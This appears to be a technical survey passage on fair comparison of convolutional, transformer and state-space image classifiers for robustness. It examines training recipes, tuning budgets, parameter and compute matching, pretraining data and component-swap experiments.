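Researchers usually compare architectures by training them all with the same recipe or by using the best available recipe for each. Both approaches can reasonably be called fair, but they measure different things and can produce opposite rankings.

### One shared recipe or the best recipe for each

Let $\bar{R}(a,t)$ be the average score of architecture $a$ over many runs of recipe $t$. With a shared recipe, Q's lead over P is the gap $G(t)$ defined earlier. With the best recipe for each, it is

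$$G^{*} = \max_t \bar{R}(Q,t) - \max_t \bar{R}(P,t)$$

$G(t)$ is the change in score when an engineer swaps one architecture for the other without changing the training. Structural explanations are about this quantity, although a comparison using one recipe cannot show that the same architecture would lead with others. $G^{*}$ is more useful to an engineer who can retune the training and wants the highest score. In the invented table where the gap reverses, Q leads by four points with recipe 1 and P leads by four with recipe 2. P also leads by four when each uses its best recipe, so a researcher who compared them only with recipe 1 would recommend the wrong architecture.

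A shared training recipe was often developed for one of the architectures being compared. Wightman and colleagues developed their A1 and A3 recipes for ResNet-50 and then applied them unchanged to other networks. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Network | Earlier recipe | A1, 600 epochs | A3, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 80.6 | 73.8 |
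| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 80.4 | 76.0 |

DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 by 3.7 points when each uses its earlier recipe and by 0.2 when both use the A1 recipe, but loses by 4.3 when both use the A3 recipe. Some networks are even harder to fit to a shared recipe. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that MobileNet and EfficientNet, two families of small convolutional networks, work well almost only with the RMSProp optimiser.

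The best recipe also depends on which score researchers want to maximise. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 models under standard training and under the A1 recipe, which Wightman and colleagues had tuned for clean accuracy. On images from other domains, the models kept 52% of their clean accuracy with standard training and 31% with A1. On corrupted images, they kept 50% and 6%. The size of the loss under A1 is uncertain, because 6% is low enough to suggest a fault in the testing.

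### Published models at their best

Pinto and colleagues argued for the second standard. They objected that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by shortening its training and removing some of its regularisation, which makes the results less useful to someone looking for the most robust model. They used checkpoints from timm, a public library of image models, that had been trained with the recipes their designers chose. The models came from two convolutional families (BiT and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin), all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

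Pinto and colleagues first tested whether attention helps a network avoid shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. After fine-tuning on these pairs for three epochs, every network classified matching pairs perfectly. They then randomised one half of each test image. With random photographs, accuracy stayed above 99% for every network except ViT-L/16, which fell to 95.7%. With random digits, accuracy dropped to about 48% for most networks and 52.8% for ViT-L/16, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both kinds of network had therefore learned the digits and largely ignored the photographs. The experiment shows that attention does not prevent shortcuts, but the scores are too similar to rank the architectures.

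Two further tests used more natural images. In the first, Pinto and colleagues replaced each photograph's background with one from the same category or from a random category. The drop in accuracy between the two versions, the background gap, measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. The second test used images whose shape and texture conflict. The table gives the results of both tests, along with accuracy on three sets of unfamiliar images. All figures are percentages except the background gap, which is in percentage points.

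| Network | Parameters (millions) | Background gap | Shape-texture conflict | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 3.5 | 30.6 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 4.5 | 27.0 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 4.3 | 30.8 | 24.2 | 43.2 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 3.6 | 35.2 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 4.5 | 30.1 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |
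| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| BiT-R152×4 | 936 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 30.8 | 47.6 | 35.1 |

ConvNeXt relied least on backgrounds. ViT-L/16 did best by far on the conflict images, but the Swin transformers did worse than ConvNeXt networks of the same size. On ImageNet-A, Swin-B and ViT-B/16 differ by 25 points although both are transformers, while Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B differ by only three.

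Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that there was "no clear winner" also takes into account several tests of how well a network's confidence reflects its accuracy. Among the networks, ViT-B/16 had the best-matched confidence on ordinary images, and Swin-L had the best on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. But the largest ConvNeXt, with 348 million parameters, was the most accurate on all four sets of shifted images they used.

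The drawback of this design is that every score reflects the training recipe as well as the architecture. ConvNeXt-B and BiT-R152×4 are both convolutional, but ConvNeXt-B scores 22 points higher on ImageNet-A with less than a tenth of the parameters. The cause could be ConvNeXt's newer architecture, its newer training recipe or both. ConvNeXt's recipe is close to those of the transformers, so its near-tie with Swin is easier to interpret. Pinto and colleagues say that too many variables are involved to credit particular design features.

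ConvNeXt has no attention, so its scores show that a network can be this robust without attention, even if the effects of architecture and training have not been separated. To show that convolution and attention are equally good for robustness, researchers would also have to rule out that a better training recipe made up for a weaker architecture.

Pinto and colleagues rejected a shared training recipe but used a shared test procedure, which put the BiT family at a disadvantage. They resized every test image to 256×256 pixels and cropped it to 224×224, whereas timm recommends different preprocessing for each model. In their supplement, they repeated the tests with the recommended settings. BiT-R50×1 rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A and overtook ViT-B/16, at 23.3%. BiT-R152×4 rose from 30.8% to 58.5%, almost level with Swin-L. The scores of the other three families changed by less than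 a point.

This sensitivity may explain why Paul and Chen found a much larger lead for ViT over BiT on ImageNet-A than Bhojanapalli and colleagues did. *In Transformer We Trust?* repeats Paul and Chen's result and attributes ViT's large lead mainly to attention's bias toward shape. The preprocessing results make that lead doubtful, and Swin's low scores on the conflict images are evidence against that explanation.

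### The best of many trials

Comparing each architecture's best recipe is fair only if researchers searched equally hard for both. The best result of several trials tends to rise with the number of trials, even when nothing about the architecture changes. Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this effect. If researchers draw $n$ recipes at random, the expected best score is

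$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^{*}] = \sum_v v\left(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right)$$

where $V$ is the score of one random recipe. The bracket is the probability that the best of the $n$ scores is exactly $v$.

Suppose a random recipe gives architecture P a robust accuracy of 43%, 44% or 45%, and architecture Q 36%, 40% or 48%, with equal probability in each case. The best score from two trials of Q is 36% with probability 1/9, 40% with probability 3/9 and 48% with probability 5/9, which averages 44.0%.

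| Trials per architecture | P's expected best | Q's expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 47.9% |

P scores higher than Q with one or two tuning trials and lower with three or more, so the better architecture depends on the budget even when both get the same one. Unequal budgets can create a gap even when the architecture is the same. If one team tuned Q with two trials and another tuned it with ten, the second team's result would be 3.9 points higher on average.

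Card and colleagues found such a reversal when classifying the sentiment of sentences. They ran 50 random trials each for a convolutional network and for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network did better with larger budgets. They recommend publishing the whole curve of expected best scores, which requires no training beyond the search itself. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) attributes part of the language model RoBERTa's advantage over its predecessor, BERT, to the larger tuning budget of RoBERTa's developers.

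The formula assumes random and independent trials, but engineers often tune by hand and build on published recipes. An established architecture can therefore benefit from years of uncounted trials. Researchers may instead focus on a new architecture and leave the older baseline with an outdated recipe, as happened to ResNet-50 before Wightman and colleagues retuned it.

The largest study of tuning comes from another field and compares learning algorithms, not architectures. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained programs to control robots and play video games using recorded data. They tried up to 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. In robot-style tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A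 search may therefore be too short for a reliable comparison even after it has stopped finding better scores.

Omi and colleagues also compared the effects of tuning and random seeds. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar. If image classifiers behave the same way, repeating a poorly tuned recipe with many seeds would make the estimated gap more precise, but the gap would still be misleading.

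One remedy is to fix the tuning budget in advance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a competition between training methods in which each entrant gets 20 trials per task. The organisers repeat the search five times and use the median result. They choose the winning trial on validation data and score it on separate test data, which reduces the reward for lucky results. But entrants supply their own range of settings, so a more experienced team can start from a better range, and giving everyone the same number of trials does not equalise tuning.

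### Matching parameters, compute and speed

Larger networks are often more robust, so researchers try to compare networks of similar size. They usually measure size by the number of parameters, which can be misleading. Pinto and colleagues give the example of ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, with about 307 and 305 million parameters. The first divides a 224×224 image into 49 patches of 32×32 pixels, and the second into 196 patches of 16×16. Each block applies the same weights to every patch, so using four times as many patches takes about four times as much computation but barely changes the number of parameters. ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 about 61 billion. ViT-L/32 is also less accurate and less robust than ViT-B/32, which has only 88 million parameters.

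Dehghani and colleagues criticise calling a comparison fair because the parameter counts match. A network that reuses the same weights in many layers does more computation than its parameter count suggests, while a mixture-of-experts network does less because it uses only some of its sets of weights for each input. When they enlarged a small ViT by either adding blocks or widening its vectors, which version had the better trade-off between efficiency and accuracy depended on how efficiency was measured.

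Networks that need similar numbers of operations can still run at different speeds, because some operations are easier to run in parallel than others. In Wightman and colleagues' measurements, ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image and DeiT-S needs 4.6 billion, but ResNet-50 processes 44% more images per second. EfficientNet-B4 needs 4.2 billion operations and runs at less than a quarter of ResNet-50's speed. Speed also depends on the hardware and software, so a ranking of networks matched for speed on one machine may not hold on another.

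Pinto and colleagues tried to measure capacity better with two formulas from learning theory that use a network's trained weights. Neither formula consistently ranked the families by accuracy. For Swin-B, one formula gave 0.04 with pretraining and −315 without it, so it could not measure the architecture alone.

Which variable to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer with limited memory may want the best network with a given number of parameters, while someone processing live video will care more about speed. A structural explanation is more convincing if the robustness gap remains under several kinds of matching.

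### Why equal clean accuracy can mislead

Matching two networks on clean accuracy is meant to ensure that neither is simply better at recognising images, but clean accuracy itself depends on the architecture and the training recipe. If Q's architecture improves both clean accuracy and robustness, a researcher might equalise clean accuracy by training Q for less time, which could also reduce Q's robustness and hide a real advantage.

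The reverse can happen if one network reaches the same clean accuracy by training on extra data. The next table uses results from Pinto and colleagues' supplement, all obtained with the recommended preprocessing.

| Network | Pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.2% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 84.3% | 46.4% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% |

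The first two networks have almost exactly the same clean accuracy, but the transformer leads by about six points on ImageNet-A and eight on ImageNet-R. When both have the same pretraining data, the convolutional network leads by about 12 points on ImageNet-A and three on ImageNet-R. Matching on clean accuracy reverses the ordering because pretraining improves accuracy on unfamiliar images much more than clean accuracy.

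Some researchers adjust for clean accuracy statistically instead of choosing matched pairs. They fit a curve that predicts accuracy on shifted images from clean accuracy, and call a model's distance above the curve its effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can give contradictory results when the training data differ. The paper compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the clean test images came from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that does not match its training data, so the curve underestimates its accuracy on shifted images and its effective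 robustness appears higher.

Shi and colleagues therefore used two clean test sets, one for each source of training data:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that model $f$'s scores on the two clean tests predict. With ImageNet as the only clean test, average effective robustness was 6.0 points for models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, and −5.1 points for models trained on ImageNet. Both averages were zero when both clean tests were used. A transformer and a convolutional network trained on different data could show a similar false gap. The correction requires knowing each model's training data, which companies often keep private. Shi and colleagues left out ImageNet-A, where image filtering changes the pattern, and they note that the relationship can also fail to hold for some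 corruptions.

### How much pretraining data can explain

Differences in pretraining data can outweigh differences in architecture. In Pinto and colleagues' supplement, ConvNeXt-B beats Swin-B on ImageNet-A by 1.4 points when neither is pretrained and by 2.8 when both are pretrained on ImageNet-21k. When only one is pretrained, that model leads, Swin-B by 14.1 points and ConvNeXt-B by 18.2.

Training both architectures on the same data removes this imbalance, but the choice of data can still favor one of them. Hesse and colleagues compared ImageNet and ImageNet-21k training for 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers. The table gives the share of clean accuracy each group kept.

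| Networks and training data | Corrupted images | Other domains | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ImageNet | 67% | 60% | 14% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet-21k | 71% | 60% | 15% |
| Transformers, ImageNet | 69% | 61% | 21% |
| Transformers, ImageNet-21k | 75% | 69% | 17% |

With the larger dataset, the transformers' lead grows from one point to nine on images from other domains but shrinks from seven points to two under attack. The groups were not matched in size or recipe, and the changes for convolutional networks were not statistically significant. Still, the pattern agrees with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding that extra data helped transformers more on corrupted images and ResNets more under attack. Training both architectures on the same dataset can therefore favour one of them, as can using the same optimiser.

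*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* compares CLIP models that OpenAI trained on a single dataset. The transformers had lower corruption errors than the ResNets, and differences in pretraining data cannot explain this. But the transformers also had higher clean accuracy, which by itself tends to lower corruption error.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied data on a much larger scale, testing 36 public models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. Most of the alterations, such as colour changes, geometric overlays, corruptions and artistic renditions, are made without searching for the worst case, so the results are better evidence about distribution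 shift than about adversarial robustness as defined here.

With $D$ training images, the fitted attack success rate in percent was

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a fall of about three points, or 13 points over the whole range. But models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters, $N$, they obtained

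$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

The contribution of data falls to about two points over the whole range, while a tenfold increase in model size is associated with a drop of more than 12 points. A study that ignored size would attribute much of this effect to the data.

The amount of data is also a poor measure of its quality. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models did almost as well after training on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to its selection of images, but DINOv2 also uses a different training method, and they did not test a version trained on unselected images. SwinV2-L reached 16.8% with 14 million images, which they take as a sign that architecture and training method can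 make up for a small dataset.

More data can still help a given network considerably, despite the small coefficient for data. ImageNet-21k has roughly ten times as many images as ImageNet, and pretraining on it raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points and Swin-B's by almost 13. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that a CLIP model of a given architecture was almost always more robust when its training set was larger. Their equation averages over models that also differ in architecture, image selection and training method, any of which can mask the benefit of extra data.

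## Changing one architectural component at a time

When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with the same recipe, DeiT-S remained more robust to corrupted and stylised images. The architecture is therefore a likely cause of that lead, but it is unclear which component is responsible, because the two networks differ in much more than attention. Paul and Chen singled out attention under the heading "Attention is Crucial for Improved Robustness", although in the text they only hypothesise that it is one of several causes.

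A component swap can test such a claim. Researchers replace one part of a network, adjust the depth or width so that the new version needs about as much computation as the old one, train both with the same recipe, and compare their scores. If $r$ is the rest of the architecture, the effect of replacing component $c$ with $c'$ under recipe $t$ is

$$\Delta_{c \to c'}(r,t) = \bar{R}(r + c',\,t) - \bar{R}(r + c,\,t)$$

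The effect of swapping a component may depend on both the rest of the network and the training recipe, so a swap in one network with one recipe does not show that the component matters in general. If the swap reduces the amount of computation, adding blocks or widening layers to restore it introduces a second change.

### Convolutional networks trained like DeiT

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, a follow-up to the recipe exchange, Wang, Bai and colleagues made a series of swaps in networks without attention. They trained every network of DeiT-S's size with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They replaced ResNet-50's block with each of four newer ones built around depthwise convolution, which applies a separate filter to each channel (one of the numbers describing a position) and needs much less computation than standard convolution. They then widened the layers and adjusted the number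 of blocks so that each network needed 4.5 to 4.8 billion operations per image, close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion.

The four networks reached clean accuracies of 79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8% for DeiT-S. DeiT-S was well ahead on Stylized-ImageNet, at 16.2% against 10.6% to 12.9%, and on ImageNet-C, with an error of 42.8 against 47.7 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues' description of the new networks as significantly less robust than DeiT is true only of these two tests. On ImageNet-R the four scored 41.3% to 42.9% and DeiT-S 41.9%, and on ImageNet-Sketch they scored 29.1% to 30.8% and DeiT-S 29.1%. ResNet-50 trailed on both, at 39.2% and 27.7%, so newer convolutional blocks were enough to remove the transformer's lead on drawings and sketches.

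### Cutting the image into patches

A ResNet's first convolution and pooling step shrink the image fourfold in each direction. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a patch step like ViT's, using patches of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The table gives the results for the inverted block, one of the four blocks. All figures are percentages, and lower is better for corruption error.

| Entry of the image | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | Corruption error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
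|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's own | 80.0 | 10.8 | 47.7 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| 4-pixel patches | 80.2 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 29.8 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 14.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 31.8 |
| 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 17.2 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 32.4 |
| DeiT-S, for comparison | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

With 16-pixel patches, this convolutional network matched or beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests, although its clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points. In the other three blocks, the same patch size improved every robustness score by at least 1.1 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 points, so better recognition does not explain the gain in robustness. Patches of 4 pixels, by contrast, raised the corruption error in three of the four blocks.

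However, the swap changes more than the patch size. Wang and colleagues removed later shrinking steps to end with the same 7×7 grid, so a network with 16-pixel patches works on a coarse 14×14 grid almost from the start. They also added blocks to restore the computation. One of their side experiments helps separate these changes by replacing the patch step with four 3×3 convolutions that each halve the grid, which shrinks the image just as much without large patches. The table averages the results over the four blocks.

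| Entry of the image | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's own | 79.8% | 11.6% | 48.7 |
| four small convolutions | 79.5% | 16.5% | 48.0 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.1% | 16.9% | 43.7 |

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the small convolutions contribute little to robustness holds for corrupted images but not for stylised images, where these convolutions bring nearly the whole gain. The improvement on stylised images therefore seems to come mostly from shrinking the image early, and the improvement on corrupted images mostly from the large patches themselves.

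Evidence from other models is mixed. Kim and colleagues also found that models with larger first-layer kernels or patches tend to be more robust to Gaussian noise, which a later section examines mathematically. But *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found no consistent difference between CLIP transformers with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches.

### Larger kernels and fewer activations

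Wang and colleagues enlarged the depthwise kernels in steps from 3×3 to 13×13 to imitate the long range of self-attention. Clean accuracy and robustness generally rose with kernel size and then levelled off. Depthwise convolution made the test practical because going from 3×3 to 13×13 usually added only 0.3 billion operations per image. In an ordinary ResNet-50, going from 3×3 to just 5×5 would raise the total per image from 4.1 to 7.4 billion.

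They based their third change on the observation that a transformer block has fewer activation and normalisation layers than a ResNet block. Each of their blocks has three convolutions, each followed by an activation, and they tried keeping only one of the three activations. The next table gives the clean accuracy for each choice. "Widen" and "narrow" are 1×1 convolutions that increase and reduce the number of channels.

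| Block | Order of convolutions | All three kept | Only 1st | Only 2nd | Only 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | narrow, depthwise, widen | 79.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Inverted | widen, depthwise, narrow | 80.0% | 80.7% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Depthwise first | depthwise, widen, narrow | 79.7% | 67.8% | 80.1% | 68.7% |
| Depthwise last | widen, narrow, depthwise | 79.6% | 80.7% | 70.1% | 68.8% |

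Keeping only the first activation raises accuracy by 0.7 points in the inverted block and lowers it by 11.9 points in the block that starts with the depthwise convolution. Corruption error improves from 47.7 to 46.4 in the first case and worsens from 47.9 to 65.0 in the second. Whether using fewer activations helps therefore depends on the block design.

In the table, accuracy stays above 79% whenever the remaining activation acts on the wide representation and drops below 75% whenever it acts on the narrow one. This is probably because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer. In the depthwise-first block with only its first activation, no activation separates the widening layer from the narrowing one, so the extra width adds nothing to what the block can compute.

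Even in the best position, removing activations did not always help. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.3 to 3.4 points, but its effect on corruption error ranged from a 2.4-point improvement to a 0.4-point deterioration. Wang and colleagues then removed two of the three normalisation layers. Their results for this step contain identical rows for two different blocks, probably a copying error, so the best position for the remaining normalisation layer is uncertain.

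### Combining the changes

Wang and colleagues also trained most combinations of the three changes. The table gives the corruption errors, with DeiT-S at 42.8 for comparison. The larger kernel is 11×11, except in the inverted block, where they used 7×7 because 11×11 made training unstable.

| Changes | Bottleneck | Inverted | Depthwise first | Depthwise last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
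| 16-pixel patches | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 |
| fewer activations and normalisations | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| patches, larger kernel | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| patches, fewer layers | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| larger kernel, fewer layers | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| all three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 |

Patches have the largest effect, lowering the error by 4.0 to 5.8 points on their own. In networks with fewer activations and normalisations, a larger kernel lowers the error by 0.3 to 4.1 points with ResNet's original input layers, but with patches its effect ranges from lowering the error by 0.7 points to raising it by 0.9. The two changes may have partly the same effect, because a 3×3 kernel after a 16-pixel patch step already spans 48 pixels of the image, compared with 12 pixels early in the original network.

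According to Wang and colleagues, the three design changes work even better together. On corrupted images, this clearly holds only for the depthwise-first block. With the inverted and depthwise-last blocks, a network with two of the changes had an error about a point lower than the network with all three. Differences this small may be noise, because each intermediate network appears to come from a single run.

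Wang and colleagues trained each of the four final networks with three seeds. The next table compares the range of the four averages with the single published result for DeiT-S.

| | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | Corruption error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned networks | 79.2–79.7% | 19.2–19.8% | 41.2–41.9 | 45.8–48.7% | 32.6–35.0% |
| Largest standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
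| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |

The leads of three points or more on the other three shifted tests are much larger than the variation between seeds. The leads of 0.9 to 1.6 points on ImageNet-C are less conclusive, since DeiT-S's own score may vary by about half a point. The comparison also favours the convolutional networks, because Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen their patch size, kernel size and activation positions by scores on these same tests, while DeiT-S was not tuned this way.

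DeiT-S keeps a clear lead on ImageNet-A, scoring 19.9% while the redesigned networks score 11.8% to 14.0%. At a resolution of 320×320 pixels, its lead shrinks to between 1.3 and 4.6 points, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in these photographs are unusually small. This is consistent with the architectures, since DeiT-S keeps a 14×14 grid to the end while the redesigned networks shrink theirs to 7×7. ImageNet-A may also disadvantage close relatives of ResNet-50, because it was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

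All of these results come from one training recipe, designed for the transformer. For larger networks, Wang and colleagues switched to ConvNeXt's recipe. Three of their four large networks beat DeiT-B on every shifted test reported at that size, but they differed from DeiT-B in both recipe and architecture, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Nobody has shown that the three changes help across a range of recipes.

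Wang and colleagues also changed the architecture only during training, by adding parallel branches with smaller kernels. Because convolution is linear, these branches can be merged into the large kernel afterwards, which leaves the test-time architecture unchanged. With the depthwise-last block, the corruption error still fell from 41.6 to 38.1. In the larger version of that network, the improvement was only 0.7 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

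### What is left for self-attention

A convolutional network can thus match DeiT-S on four tests of shifted data without any attention, so this level of robustness does not require attention. Attention may still contribute to the robustness of DeiT-S, since two architectures can be similarly robust for different reasons. Wang and colleagues did not test this by removing attention from a transformer. The hybrid network of Bai and colleagues does not isolate the effect of attention either, because it added attention together with other transformer parts.

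*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for RepLKNet, a much larger attention-free network with kernels of up to 31×31 pixels. Its mean corruption error was 36.5, compared with 45.5 for the larger transformer ViT-L/16, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The gap may be exaggerated, because the ViT figure is identical to Paul and Chen's and may come from a different test procedure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the two models about equally accurate at the highest corruption severity. They compared published checkpoints, so the result shows what a convolutional network can achieve but not how much the large kernels contributed.

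*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents the strongest case for attention. It compares a ResNet-50, improved step by step, with a 12-block ViT-S trained with the same DeiT recipe.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 76.0% | 38.8% |
| with the DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% |
| and squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8% | 50.1% |
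| and strided convolution | 80.2% | 52.1% |
| ViT-S, DeiT recipe | 79.9% | 58.0% |

Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken channels. Strided convolution replaces average pooling for shrinking the grid. In this sequence, the recipe closes 5.1 points of the 19.2-point gap and the two architectural changes close 8.2, which leaves 5.9. This remainder is the combined effect of all the remaining differences between the two networks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may come from self-attention, but their improved ResNet-50 also lacked 16-pixel patches, large kernels and a transformer's sparser activations, and Wang and colleagues later closed the gap with those changes.

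The two papers report corruption errors on different scales. Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.1% for DeiT-S, which is an average error of 41.9%, and an mCE of 56.2 for their nearly identical ViT-S. Wang and colleagues' figure of 42.8 is close to the average error, so they probably did not divide by AlexNet's errors. Bai and colleagues give the same figure for the same architecture and recipe, so they probably didn't either.

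Zhou and colleagues also compared three networks of 22 to 29 million parameters on ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, scored 59.1%, Swin-T 55.4% and DeiT-S 58.1%. As in Shao and colleagues' attack tests, attention did not guarantee a higher score. Zhou and colleagues attribute Swin's result to its windowed attention, which has to select something even when a window contains nothing important. They argue that global attention still has an advantage because DeiT-S retains 72.7% of its clean accuracy and ConvNeXt-T 72.0%, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence without repeated runs. Swin and DeiT also differ in more than their windows, so the windowing explanation remains untested.

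Their own design, the fully attentional network (FAN), adds a step that reweights channels. FAN raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.6 points in ViT-S, 4.0 in Swin-T and 1.7 in ConvNeXt-T, where it also replaced the later convolutional stages. They take this as support for attention, but the added step acts on channels, not between patches. The FAN version of ViT-S scored 61.7% when this step used self-attention over channels and 62.0% when it used the simpler squeeze-and-excitation. Reweighting channels therefore seems to help whether or not it uses self-attention.

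### Replacing attention with state-space layers

Researchers can also replace attention with another way of exchanging information between patches. A state-space layer reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary $h$ of what it has read:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch and $y_t$ is the output. In Mamba, the best-known version, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ depend on the patch, so the layer can store and retrieve information selectively.

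Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, trained three networks with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. One used self-attention, one Mamba, and one linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less compute. The training recipes differed only in numerical precision, gradient clipping and the final learning rate. All figures are accuracies in percent.

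| Exchange between patches | Clean | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-attention | 78.2 | 25.5 | 15.4 | 38.0 |
| Mamba | 78.1 | 27.6 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| linear attention | 74.7 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 32.7 |

Mamba and self-attention have equal clean accuracy, but Mamba scores 2.1 points higher on sketches and self-attention scores 4.9 points higher on ImageNet-R. Yang and colleagues explain the results by matrix rank, which limits how varied the exchange between patches can be. Self-attention has the highest rank and linear attention the lowest, but Mamba's lead on sketches does not fit that ranking. Linear attention does worst throughout, but its clean accuracy is also 3.5 points lower. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to a direct swap of attention, though the Mamba network has 24 layers where a standard ViT-B has 12, and Yang and colleagues report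 no repeated runs.

*MuonSSM* (2026) makes a narrower change, replacing only the state-space layers in MambaVision, a network that combines Mamba with attention. The attention layers, patch step and training schedule stay the same. The new layers reduced corruption error and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A. The paper attributes these gains to less reliance on texture, but the scores alone do not show why robustness improved.

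Changing several components at once can hide a larger effect from another design choice. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) trained CLIP-style models on the same 12 million captioned images and replaced both the image and text transformers with Mamba networks. The two Mamba versions averaged 34.8% and 35.2% on five shifted test sets, while the best transformer averaged 33.2%. A plain ViT, which differs from that transformer mainly in how it encodes patch positions, averaged 27.2%. The gap between the two transformers was about three times as large as the gap that Shabtay and colleagues attribute to Mamba. All the image networks started from ImageNet checkpoints, and differences in how those checkpoints were trained may account for some of either gap.

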